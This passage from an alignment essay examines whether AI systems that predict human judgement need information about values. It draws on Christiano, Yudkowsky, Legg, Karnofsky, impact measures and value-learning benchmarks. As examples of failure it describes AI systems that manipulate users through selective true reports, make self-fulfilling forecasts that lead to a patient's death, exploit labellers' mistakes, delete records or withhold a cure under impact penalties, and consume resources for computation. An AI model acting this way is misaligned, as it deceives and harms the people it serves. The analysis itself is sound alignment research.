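Dewey then asked whether a "safe" predictor differed from an accurate one. Taylor answered that a very accurate predictor would be safe, but one that was only somewhat accurate could be dangerous. She was putting the argument as strongly as she could and wasn't fully persuaded by it herself. Neural networks have since learned to carry out long plans without a hand-built planning module. This supports Dewey's view of how people might build such a predictor, but it isn't evidence about whether the network's remaining errors would be about goals.

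Taylor's answer also assumes that the process is worth predicting. Readers of *Formalizing value extrapolation* worried that the simulated people might be selfish and have the AI serve them instead of the biological humans. A perfect predictor would reproduce that outcome. Greater accuracy only reduces errors in the prediction, so people still have to design a process whose result they would want.

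### When errors about goals cost more

Suppose the panel has to choose the safest of several plans for the hospital. Each plan has a safety score and a speed score, which are unrelated, and both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One predictor wrongly believes that the panel wants speed, so it names the fastest plan, which on average has a safety score of 0. Another predictor knows the goal but plans badly. It overlooks half of the plans and names the safest of the rest. The average loss of safety, compared with the plan the panel would have chosen, is:

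| Number of plans | Wrong goal, perfect planning | Right goal, half the plans overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.20 |

Having the wrong goal leads to a larger loss than planning badly in every row, and the gap widens as the number of plans grows. More plans give the panel a chance to do better, but the predictor with the wrong goal uses the extra choice only to find faster plans. A bad planner with the right goal still benefits from the extra choice.

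But the predictor in the first column has the goal completely wrong. Suppose instead that its idea of safety is slightly distorted, so that its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the panel's. Its loss with 100 plans is then 5% of 2.51, or about 0.13, which is half the bad planner's loss. Overlooking half the plans causes a larger loss than the distorted goal whenever the correlation is above about 0.9. So errors about goals aren't always the worst, even for a predictor that works by planning.

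Errors about facts can harm a prediction as much as errors about values. Suppose the panel will approve the triage software if its benefit *B* is greater than *w* × *h*, where *h* is the number of strokes it will cause staff to miss and *w* is how much the panel minds each one. Because *w* and *h* are multiplied, a predictor that mistakenly doubles *w* makes the same error about the verdict as one that doubles *h*. The modelling claim is therefore false as a general rule about value-driven systems.

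The separation is more plausible where mistakes about facts will come to light and mistakes about values won't. The hospital can count missed strokes, but if the council acts on a predicted verdict and sends the panel home, nobody will learn how much the panel would have ended up minding those strokes. Taylor saw an advantage in building AI around short-term predictions of people, because one can test those predictions against reality. She knew of no similar test for whether a program had the right concept of what it was supposed to pursue, and Soares agreed that this was a point in favour of short-term prediction. Predictions of Christiano's deliberation would be much harder to test, because the deliberation is hypothetical and may last for a very long time.

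### Being uncertain about the verdict

In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano argues that as long as an AI is uncertain about what the reflection would conclude, it will act sensibly in light of that uncertainty. On this view, an approximate prediction is a set of probabilities rather than a single best guess, and the AI maximises the expected score given those probabilities, so nobody has to define a tolerable error.

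Q can help a great deal by flagging the cases it might get wrong. Suppose the council can consult the real panel on any case, and each consultation adds 2 to its loss. If the council knows only that Q is wrong 1% of the time, it should consult the panel every time, which cuts its expected loss from 10 to 2. If Q can also flag a doubtful tenth of cases that contains all of its errors, the council need only consult the panel on those, and its expected loss falls to 0.2, even though Q's guesses are no more accurate.

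The council still had to know that an error about the goal loses about 1,000. If it lost only 1, the council should never consult the panel. In Christiano's scheme, this information comes from the same source as everything else, the score U′, which already reflects how bad each action is. The AI can therefore use a rough estimate of U′ to find where it needs a better one. If it thinks an action might score −1,000, it should estimate the probability carefully, since an error of one in a thousand changes the expected score by 1. If an action will score either 0 or 1, an error of ten percentage points changes the expected score by only 0.1.

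The tolerance remains, but the AI can work it out as part of the prediction. If the AI's estimate of U′ is within δ of the truth for every action, the action it picks is at most 2δ worse than the best one, because it can overrate its own choice by δ and underrate the best one by δ. The margin δ is in units of U′, so it is an amount of value, not a number of errors.

The guarantee has to cover every action. An AI could estimate U′ exactly for 999 actions out of 1,000 but mistake the remaining one, which is disastrous, for the best. Its error rate would be 0.1%, yet it would choose the disastrous action every time. Anything that searches for the highest estimate will tend to find estimates that are too high, so good average accuracy is much less reassuring for an AI that acts on its predictions than for one that only answers questions.

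How worrying this is depends on which actions the AI is likely to get wrong. Christiano's torture example suggests that some of the worst mistakes are also the easiest to avoid, since even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they would object. But the AI would need to get these things right from the beginning. A reader of *Formalizing value extrapolation* noted that although the AI isn't required to run the deliberation, it might have to in practice, and might then use up the universe for computing power. A good prediction of the deliberation's verdict would rule that out, but only if the AI made the prediction before it started.

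### Whether statistical closeness is enough

The claim that statistical size doesn't show which errors matter is too strong, because a small enough error can't matter much when the stakes are bounded. A common measure of the difference between two forecasts is their *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event. If the best and worst possible outcomes differ in value by *M*, and a forecast is within a distance *d* of the true probabilities, then the expected value it implies is wrong by at most *M* × *d*. With *M* = 1,000, a distance of 0.00005 keeps the error within 0.05 however the outcomes are valued within that range, so the user only has to know how much could be at stake.

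This works well for a predictor that is nearly perfect, but it doesn't help us choose between P and Q. If we know only that P is wrong 5% of the time and that a single error could cause a loss of up to 1,000, its expected loss could be as high as 50. The same calculation gives 10 for Q. P's true expected loss is 0.05, but we can't calculate that without knowing what its errors are about and how much they matter.

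Engineers could try something similar with the simulated brain. Because of chaos, a simulation can't match one particular run of the biological brain, but neither could the brain itself if it started again with a few molecules moved. A simulation might then be adequate if it differs from the brain no more than two such runs of the brain would differ from each other. This standard is close to purely factual, but the engineers must still decide which brain states to count, since a feverish or drunk brain is also behaving naturally. The larger problem is that the standard may be too demanding to meet. If the engineers have to fall short of it somewhere, they must again decide which shortfalls matter.

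How accurate a prediction must be also depends on whether deliberation corrects small errors or magnifies them. If a panel would reach the same verdict from many starting points, the predictor hardly needs to know who will speak first. Christiano's critics feared that deliberation would magnify small errors. One suggested that the person's early decisions about their surroundings would affect all their later ones, and that somebody who created an attractive companion might put off the work for ever. The critic also thought that a person confined for years to answer an easy moral question might eventually give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person in his version could make life very pleasant, though he accepted that their values might change in other ways. For instance, they would probably realise that they were hypothetical, which might change their views about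 the moral importance of hypothetical people.

No experiment can settle that dispute, but the council could give several panels the same records and see whether they agree. If they do, a rough model of the members may be enough to predict the verdict. If they don't, even a very good predictor can give only the odds, and the council might reconsider its promise to adopt whatever a single panel decides.

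### Learning the values as facts

A purely factual predictor can learn the panel's values, just as it can learn what the nurses dread, and infer which mistakes in predicting the verdict the members would mind most. It would then have a tolerance for error to use in its forecast.

The argument involves two sets of values, however, which are easier to tell apart when they conflict. A security firm that predicts where burglars will strike has to know what burglars want, because that determines where they go. But which of its mistakes matter most depends on what householders want, and they would much rather lose a bicycle from the garage than find a burglar in the house. The firm can learn what both groups want as a matter of fact, but someone still has to decide that it should grade its forecasts by the householders' priorities.

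The people who will live with the panel's verdict largely share the values that produce it, so it is easy to overlook that the panel's values and theirs are separate. This is probably why the argument seems most convincing for systems that people build to serve them, where a mistake about the system's values is usually also a mistake about something its users care about. There is no such link for burglars, and a forecaster who gets their motives slightly wrong may still predict correctly which houses they will go to.

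Values are also harder to learn from behaviour than most facts are. *Normative assumptions* represents a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where the reward *R* describes what the person wants and the planner *p* describes how they turn wants into actions, including any biases. Different pairs can produce the same behaviour, so observation can't distinguish between them. Suppose a nurse sends every patient with chest pain straight to a doctor. She may want to catch heart attacks and be good at it, or she may want to miss them and always choose the worst possible way to do it.

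Nobody would take the second description seriously, but rejecting it requires an assumption that doesn't come from the observations. People make such assumptions all the time and often agree on them. *Anchoring*, for example, is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. *Normative assumptions* points out that almost everyone regards this as a bias rather than something people value.

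If the council only wants to know what the nurse will do tomorrow, it doesn't matter which description the predictor uses. The same would be true of the panel's verdict if both descriptions were accurate about six months of deliberation as well. This is an attraction of defining a goal as the result of deliberation, because the predictor never has to say which of a person's wants are the real ones. (Whether what people would approve of is also what is right is a further question.)

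The predictor has probably seen the nurse only on ordinary working days. If she has six months to notice and correct her mistakes, she will go on catching heart attacks if the first description is right, but start to miss them if the second is. More realistic pairs of descriptions raise the same problem. A resident who opposes the software may have an irrational fear of computers that would fade with better information, or may firmly believe that a person should decide who waits. Their behaviour so far might fit both descriptions, but the predicted verdict could depend on which one the predictor uses.

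Another option is to infer the panel's goal from its past decisions, without predicting what it would conclude after deliberating. If those decisions are efficient, meaning that no member could be made better off without making another worse off, then under some standard assumptions the panel acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. A predictor could roughly infer that sum from enough decisions. But real committees are seldom that efficient, because they get tired, put things off and leave obvious bargains unmade. To separate what the members want from their failures in pursuing it, the predictor would still have to work out what they would agree to after thinking it through.

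### Preserving more than matters

Engineers might be able to avoid some of these judgements by drawing up a broad list of properties, such as memory, mood and reaction time, and requiring the simulated brain to leave all of them unchanged on average. They would then not have to decide which of its errors are important. The list can include unimportant properties without harm, as long as it includes everything important. A broad category may also be much easier to describe to a machine than exactly what people care about.

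A predictor needs more capacity if it has to track everything that might matter instead of only what does. In the earlier example, the council cares about ten of 1,000 quantities. Suppose the analyst can't identify those ten but is sure they are among a certain hundred. A predictor that tracks the hundred needs ten times as much capacity as one that tracks only the ten, but a tenth as much as one that tracks all 1,000. The extra capacity could be well worth using for someone who finds it hard to say exactly what matters.

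The engineers do need some reason to believe that the list is complete, and that belief is partly about values. A list based on standard clinical tests might omit whether the person still enjoys her husband's company. The simulation could then pass every test and still be a disaster from her point of view or her husband's.

The engineers also have to decide how far each property may move, since a simulation will never match the brain perfectly. Suppose they test 100 properties, with limits so tight that a perfectly good simulation has a 1% chance of breaching each one through harmless variation. If the breaches are independent, it has only a 37% chance of passing every test. The engineers can loosen the limits, but a change in reaction time that nobody would notice might be as large, statistically, as a change in mood that ruins someone's life. They don't need precise values to set the limits,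 and a few cautious ones on the properties that sound dangerous may be enough. So the proposal greatly reduces how much they have to know about what people care about, but they still have to know something.

### Experiments on predicting human judgement

Data on long deliberation are scarce because it is expensive to have people think for a long time. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) therefore looked at training a predictor with quick judgements as imperfect evidence of what people would say after longer thought. Their project, which involved the research organisation Ought, collected 25,000 probability judgements from people who had different amounts of time to think. Some questions required rough estimates of strange combined quantities, and others required checking news stories with the help of online research. The researchers hoped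 the predictions would be calibrated but didn't expect them to be very accurate.

The researchers tried several methods, including some that recommend films by finding users with similar tastes. The results were disappointing, and the team concluded that the dataset was probably a poor test of the idea. Slow judgements were better than fast ones, but by less than expected. Individual differences were also hard to distinguish from random noise, so the algorithms couldn't learn much from similarities between people or identify those with especially good judgement.

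The small gap between fast and slow answers is a problem for any experiment like this. If thinking for longer changes one answer in ten, a program that copies the quick answer will be right about the slow one 90% of the time, even though it has learned nothing about deliberation. It will be wrong whenever deliberation changed the answer. Evans and colleagues expected that a system trained to match fast judgements might do well on slow ones at first and then diverge from them. They suggested recording the individual steps of people's reasoning and their web searches, which would give a predictor more to learn from. But both kinds of question had correct answers, so the experiment could provide little evidence on whether errors about values are worse than other errors.

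A more recent experiment tested predictions of values directly. The General Social Survey has asked Americans about subjects such as same-sex relationships, marijuana and abortion for more than fifty years. Language models given the results from before a cutoff year predicted the later results 2.2 times better than standard statistical methods, such as extending the trend in a straight line. The later results could have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also had GPT-4o predict the 2024 survey, which took place after its training data ended. It predicted that attitudes would keep becoming more liberal, but they became more conservative.

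The reversal appeared across demographic groups but was concentrated among Republicans and young adults, which fits a backlash against earlier changes. GPT-4o is far behind current models, and one survey isn't enough to show that language models can't foresee such reversals. Survey answers also aren't what people would conclude after careful reflection, so the result doesn't test Christiano's proposal. But it does resemble program Q's record. A council that used the forecast to decide what residents would soon accept would have been wrong about the direction of change, and it couldn't have known this from the models' good results for earlier years.

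## Categories whose boundaries depend on values

A predictor may need information about values even when nobody in the forecast is deliberating. Suppose researchers ask an AI for a cancer cure without any important side effects. One candidate raises the patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, which probably doesn't matter. Another raises her serotonin by 5%, which changes her mood a great deal. Most people would call only the serotonin change important, although both are 5% changes in a body chemical.

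According to the category claim, an AI could predict both changes exactly and still not know which to avoid. A variable is important to someone if changing it changes their expected utility, and the facts about body chemistry are compatible with any utility function. Someone who cared only about having a steady thyroid would judge the two drugs the opposite way while accepting all the same predictions. So getting better at predicting chemistry doesn't, by itself, make an AI better at identifying the important changes.

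The amount of extra information the AI needs depends on the shape of the boundary. If the AI tracks 1,000 variables and ten are important, naming those ten takes about 78 bits, roughly as much as ten typed characters. But importance also depends on circumstances, since a change in mood that relieves one patient might endanger another. Twenty yes-or-no circumstances combine in about a million ways, and a boundary with no pattern would take about a million bits to describe, one for each combination. The AI will have concepts such as "thyroid" and "serotonin" because they help it predict biology, but a description of "important" in those terms could still be very long. People easily underestimate this because they use their own values to judge what is important without conscious effort.

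A million bits is the worst case, though. If people's values have a pattern, a much shorter description may be enough.

### Poisons and frozen brains

Poisons have little in common chemically, because they are grouped by how they interact with the human body. Yet if "poison" means a substance that kills in small doses, experiments can settle which substances qualify. A category's boundary can therefore be very irregular without depending on values. People also use "poison" for anything that is bad for you, and in that sense they may disagree about whether vodka is a poison even if they agree about what it does to the liver. A good test for a value-laden category is whether two people who agree on every prediction could still draw its boundary in different places.

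Classifying a new case can depend on values that made no difference to earlier ones. Programmers might teach an AI the category "person" using living people as positive examples and rocks as negative ones, without including a cryonically suspended brain, which is preserved at a very low temperature in the hope of reviving it. By most physical measures, such as temperature and electrical activity, the brain is more like a rock than a living person, so the simplest rule that fits the examples will probably exclude it. But someone who wants to avoid harming thinking beings would presume it is a person until shown otherwise.

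Whether anyone could revive the brain is a factual question. Two people might agree that the chance is 1% and still disagree about how to treat the brain. Someone who thinks that destroying a person is 1,000 times as bad as preserving a lifeless brain for nothing should protect it if the chance exceeds about 0.1%, while someone who puts the ratio at 50 should protect it only above about 2%. This ratio can't be inferred from the living people and rocks in the training examples.

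### Yudkowsky and Legg

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, made a similar argument in *Magical Categories* (2008) against a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that a machine with those values might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would be able to make distinctions that are trivial for people.

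The same photographs of smiles fit many different concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Very many of these agree with any realistic set of training labels. Which one a learner adopts depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.

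Yudkowsky also cited Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to withdraw life support. An AI couldn't learn from labeled pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether withdrawing her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that divided her family wouldn't affect how anyone labeled the pictures.

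One commenter objected that the counting argument would imply that learning from examples never works, when it often does. A learner that prefers simple rules can generalise well from a few examples. The objection is fair against the counting argument alone, but it leaves open whether value-laden boundaries are among the rules that are simple for such a learner.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find them. In his comments on Yudkowsky's post, he agreed that maximising smiling faces would be a bad goal. But he argued that intelligence requires forming deep, reliable abstractions, so a superintelligence wouldn't confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident. Such mistakes come from small, biased sets of examples, and a machine with wide experience would avoid them. It would form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness,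 which people themselves struggle to define. He suspected it wouldn't be very hard for researchers to then find those models inside the machine and make them its goals.

Legg believed that categories exist in the world "in some sense", because the world has structure. An intelligent agent should learn this structure even when it has no obvious use, because the agent's goals or surroundings may change.

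Yudkowsky answered that telling things apart differs from classifying them. A superintelligence would notice that a smiling face with half its skin burned off is unusual, but noticing this doesn't determine whether it counts as a smile. There also isn't one deep abstraction for each thing. An apple is a red object, a product of evolution and an economic resource, and the best description depends on the decision someone has to make.

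He granted that one can usually separate the structure useful for prediction from that useful for decisions, much as one separates probabilities from utilities. He gave "poison" as an example of a complicated boundary that experiments can find. He thought morality was different because people say yes to cocaine, and to arguments with flaws they haven't noticed. To predict their answers accurately, one must count drugs and bad arguments among the causes of a yes. The task of prediction therefore doesn't by itself separate "right" from "what makes people say yes".

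This seems too strong for a predictor that learns from everything people do and write. Someone who agrees to a plan while drugged may regret it the next day, so predicting their behaviour next week requires distinguishing that agreement from a sober one. People also argue constantly about consent and manipulation, and predicting those arguments requires learning the distinctions they draw. Learning what people call right therefore helps with predicting what they do and say.

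Yudkowsky, though, meant something closer to the verdict of Christiano's hypothetical deliberation, in which people have corrected their mistakes. A predictor can't check its guesses against such a verdict. Even if it learns both concepts, accuracy alone doesn't favor using one over the other when somebody asks for a "good" outcome.

### Whether different learners find the same concepts

Legg's position anticipated the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which says that different learners in the same environment tend to converge on the same concepts. *Alignment By Default*, a 2020 essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, illustrates it with trees. The positions of a tree's molecules have no detectable effect on anything far away, because noise drowns them out. The concept "tree" leaves out such details and keeps what helps to predict distant things, so it is useful to a predictor with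 limited capacity. Neural networks trained only to predict often develop a simple internal signal for trees.

Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictors would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values. But he agreed that predictive power alone isn't enough to define those values. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a person could predict everything she does without having any part labelled "values". Connecting what people value to something in a model is known as the *pointers problem*. He later clarified that he endorses only the narrower claim that the things people value are natural abstractions, and is agnostic about whether human values themselves are. His best guess in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AIs to have alien concepts, at least where it matters.

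In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a theorem about when one agent's concepts must translate into another's. Their agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about some observations but may explain them with different *latent variables*, which are quantities that a model infers but nobody observes directly. Each agent's latent variable must satisfy a condition called *mediation*, which means that once you know its value, learning one observation doesn't help you predict another. Alice's variable also has *redundancy* if she could work out its value from any single observation.

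Temperature in a gas at equilibrium has both properties, because you can measure it in any large region, and once you know it, the details of one region give you no further information about a distant one. If Alice's variable has both properties, any variable Bob uses is guaranteed to determine it. Without redundancy this isn't guaranteed, because Bob could use one of the observations as his variable, and that observation might not determine Alice's variable. If the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem still holds approximately.

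It doesn't show that value-laden categories meet these conditions, and many sets of observations have no natural latent variable. As a rough illustration, let the observations be the opinions of the city's residents. Nearly all of them would call a fatal overdose a harm, so a learner could pick up that verdict from any of them. They have no shared verdict on vodka, and most have probably never thought about frozen brains. If convergence works this way, it will be most reliable in cases people find easy.

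Experiments on neural networks also suggest a limited kind of convergence. The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size inflates the usual measures of similarity. Wider networks can look more alike by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers to search for the best match. The study corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, where no real correspondence remains. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. The networks still matched in which items they placed close together, but not in the distances between them.

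*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) concludes that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters represent their inputs similarly but reason differently. On one standard measure, untrained models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which suggests that much of the similarity comes from their shared design. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that studies of convergence can disagree because they apply different standards, such as shared neighbours or matching distances.

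If two models agree about which things are similar, that may be enough for them to share a rough concept of a tree, but it doesn't fix a category's boundary. Both models might place vodka near whisky, and bleach near drain cleaner, and still disagree about which substances count as "poison".

### Predicting some values from others

A learner might not need to find each boundary separately if people's values are connected. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that we often predict what strangers want in situations they have never faced. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident, based on things the cousin almost certainly values, such as his health, that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight.

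On this account, people value many outcomes only as means to others. The value of an outcome *o* is:

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Σ D(*o*, *x*)

Here r(*o*) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake, and D(*o*, *x*) is the difference the person believes *o* makes to the expected value of a further outcome *x*. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to Miriam, that avoiding it is worth 0, and that she believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 15% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth −5 − (−15) = 10 to her, even if she gets nothing else from it. If she believed she was already immune, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her.

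The same reasoning can identify which side effects of the cancer drugs are important. An AI that knows the patient cares about her mood, and knows what serotonin does, can work out that the serotonin change is important without being told. The boundary between important and unimportant effects is irregular in chemical terms, but a short list of basic values could generate it when combined with the causal knowledge a good predictor already has. This greatly weakens the argument that "important" needs a very long description, but it doesn't refute the category claim, because the AI still needs the basic values.

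The method also helps less when basic values conflict or people's beliefs are wrong. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes it is nearly harmless. His desire to smoke is easy to predict, but whether losing his cigarettes counts as a bad side effect depends on whether the standard is what he wants now or what he would want if he knew the facts.

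### A test of learning from examples

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models learn a person's values or superficial preferences when the person's choices fit both. In their example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, and these doctors all happen to be in family medicine. An assistant that learned the patient's value would recommend any doctor who explains things well, but one that learned the superficial pattern would recommend only family doctors.

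In each trial, the researchers showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user. The user might, for example, always prefer an option that avoided harm and used formal language to one that promoted justice and used informal language. The model then had to predict the user's choice after the styles were swapped, so that the option that avoided harm used informal language. The researchers used eleven values, including fairness-like duties and respect for tradition, and twenty superficial preferences, in eight areas such as healthcare and finance. They measured the share of predictions that followed the value, which would be 0.50 if the model guessed.

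The nine models averaged 0.30, and every model scored below chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and extra examples made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25. Telling them explicitly to follow the deeper value raised it only to 0.33. Scores varied by value, from below average for keeping promises to 0.51 for tradition.

These results support Yudkowsky's point that examples don't fully determine a category's boundary, so where the learner draws it depends on the learner's bias. In this test, the bias was usually towards the superficial pattern. Following that pattern isn't always a mistake, because the user's choices fitted both patterns perfectly and real people sometimes choose on style. The low score under explicit instructions is more worrying, since those instructions specified which kind of pattern to follow.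 When the researchers instead told models which values the options expressed, the models matched them accurately, so the difficulty seems to have been inferring the relevant value from the choices.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to how today's models would do. The experiment gave the models examples only in the prompt, without further training. It also tested which of two cues a model follows, which is easier to measure than whether a model would classify a frozen brain as intended.

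### Knowing a boundary and being guided by it

Current language models can explain why molecular smiley faces wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted people to be happy, so Legg's prediction about what machines would come to understand has held up well. Readers still argue about whether this refutes Yudkowsky, who described the main problem as communicating boundaries that no training data can fully settle. But he also imagined a machine that had learned exactly what Hibbard meant by a smile and would still go wrong, wiring people's faces into permanent smiles, because smiles were the wrong thing to pursue.

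Legg said that a superintelligence might turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it was confused. A machine can understand "happiness" and still pursue something else. The same can happen when people train a system on labels they provide. Labellers make mistakes, and a system that models those mistakes will predict the labels better than one that uses the intended concept. Training may therefore teach the system to pursue whatever looks good to the labellers. *Alignment By Default* gives only a 10–20% chance that training on such data would produce an aligned system, even if the system began with a simple representation of human values.

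A predictor that only answers questions could correctly predict which side effects a surgeon, a patient and an insurer would each call important. But if a user asks simply for "important side effects", the answer has to use one of those three standards, and predicting all of them correctly doesn't determine which one to use.

### Limiting every large impact

Designers might avoid the difficulty by having an AI limit or flag all large effects, not just bad ones. "Any large impact" may be much easier to define than "bad impact", just as a broad list of brain properties was easier to write than a list of only the ones that matter. The AI could minimise the cancer drug's effects and refer any that remained to a human. It would flag both the thyroid change and the serotonin change, and a doctor could dismiss the thyroid change without teaching the AI why.

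The designers still need a way to measure the size of a change, and a percentage can depend on the units, as the analyst's squared errors did. A rise in temperature from 37°C to 39°C is 5.4% in Celsius but 0.6% in kelvin. Dividing each change by the variable's normal variation removes this problem. Even then, if the list of variables includes the position of every air molecule, opening a door will set off countless alarms.

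*Attainable utility preservation*, a method developed by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and others, measures impact without comparing variables directly. It uses a set of auxiliary goals, which the AI isn't trying to achieve, and asks how far an action would change its ability to achieve them:

penalty(*a*) = average over goals *i* of | Qᵢ(*a*) − Qᵢ(nothing) |

Qᵢ(*a*) is how well the AI could achieve goal *i* after taking action *a*, and Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could do so after doing nothing. The AI subtracts the penalty, multiplied by a weight, from its task reward. Both gains and losses in ability increase the penalty, which discourages the AI from acquiring power it doesn't need.

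Suppose the hospital asks an AI to free up computer storage. The AI could delete old patient records, for a reward of 5, or compress them, for a reward of 4. The table gives its ability to achieve three auxiliary goals, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Retrieve an old scan | Send the monthly bills | Restock the pharmacy | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
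| Delete records | 0 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Compress records | 7 | 6 | 7 | 0.33 | 3.67 |

With a weight of 1, the AI compresses the records, although nobody has told it that deleting them would be bad. But if the designers leave out the goal of retrieving old scans, the penalty for deletion falls to 0.5 and the penalty for compression to 0. Deletion then scores 4.5 and compression 4, so the AI deletes the records. The result still depends on the designers' judgement about what might matter, because they use it to choose the goals.

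They could generate the goals at random, which has worked in small simulated worlds, but a hospital is much harder to cover. If only one of 1,000 random goals depends on old scans, losing the ability to retrieve them adds only 0.008 to the penalty. Random goals can also refer only to things the AI's model represents, so if it doesn't represent patients' privacy, none of the goals will protect it. Natural abstractions might offer a factual way to choose what to represent, by favouring whatever helps to predict distant events. That would probably include a fire or an epidemic, but a patient's embarrassment in the waiting room may have no detectable effect outside it.

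Like the list of brain properties, an impact measure needs only rough information about values, because the people who check the flags can make the finer judgements. But the designers have to make exceptions for the effects they want. A cancer cure may give someone forty more years of life. This is a very large impact, and an AI that treated it like any other large impact would have a reason to withhold the cure.

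## Telling people the consequences

An AI that refers large effects to a person has to describe them, and every description leaves something out. The reporting claim is that choosing what to include depends on values even when the forecasting is finished and correct. The best-known dispute on this subject began over safety. In 2011 and 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He asked why anyone would build a powerful AI that acts in the world when they could build one that only predicts and reports.

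### An AI like a map service

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, discussed a general AI that would work like Google Maps. (Jaan Tallinn is a programmer who co-founded Skype.) Karnofsky wrote it out as a short program:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
2. Predict the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each outcome with the utility function.
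4. Report the action with the highest score.

The report would break the action into parts and show predictions for different times and conditions. A user who disliked the plan could add a constraint and run the program again, as a driver can ask for a route that uses a particular road. Karnofsky thought only the prediction step would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers.

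He later called such a program a *tool*. In the passage quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then displays a summary of the calculation, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. An *agent* does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong action first. But because the tool is not instructed to maximise anything through what it displays, he saw no reason to expect the display to trick anyone.

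### Four unexplained parts

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky called four parts of the program "magical", meaning that nobody had explained how they would work. Earlier sections discussed two of them, the user's utility function and the model of the world that predicts what each action leads to.

The plan that a general AI reports will depend on which plans its search finds easily, as well as on what the user wants. A real map service doesn't check every route, because there are too many. It uses methods that find a good route quickly, and the fastest methods don't guarantee the best one. Search can be hard even when prediction is trivial. Anyone can work out what a given sequence of moves does to a Rubik's Cube, but mathematicians and programmers took decades to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A council that receives the top five plans for its hospital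 can't tell from the list whether the search missed a better one.

The last part is explaining the consequences to the user. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to verify that the protein would fold as predicted. The user could demand a plan she can understand, but the program would then need a way to measure whether she understood it.

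### What counts as a relevant consequence

Yudkowsky tried to state the aim of the explanation more exactly. The program would have to "increase the correspondence between the user's belief about relevant consequences and reality". Most of this is factual, since a program could compare what the user believes with what will happen, but which consequences are "relevant" is not a factual question.

Suppose the council will read ten pages. In that space a report could correct 40 of the councillors' false beliefs about floor tiles and the coffee kiosk, or three about missed strokes, which take longer to explain. A program that maximizes the number of corrected beliefs will write about the tiles and the kiosk. It will write about strokes only if each belief about strokes is given more than 13 times the weight of each of the others. The analyst's loss function uses the same kind of weights, but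 here a bigger model doesn't reduce the need for them, because the limit is the council's reading time.

With "relevant" left undefined, designers might select reports by accuracy alone. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this could go wrong. Someone asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program outputs a forecast that death is near and unavoidable, and rates it 99.999% reliable. The patient then commits suicide, as the program had predicted, so the forecast comes true and the disease is gone at no cost.

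A standard measure of accuracy can favour a forecast like this. Suppose a patient who hears an honest estimate has a 70% chance of recovering. A forecast of 70% has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecast that causes the death it predicts has an error of almost zero, so if the program chooses whichever forecast will be most accurate, it will choose that one.

Selecting reports by their results has the opposite fault. If the program predicts that the software would benefit the hospital, and that the council will approve it only if it halves deaths, the program will report that the software halves deaths, whether or not that is true. Yudkowsky added that if the goal is the user's happiness, the program has a reason to persuade her to take drugs.

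A designer could combine the two by requiring every statement to be true and letting the program choose among true statements by their results. This rules out the lie about deaths, but the program could still do a lot to steer the council. In the triage rollout that Levin studied, for example, a program choosing statements to win approval could quote the larger gain in operating margin, correctly name the accounting convention behind it, and never mention the smaller gain.

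### Fixed reports and ordinary decision support

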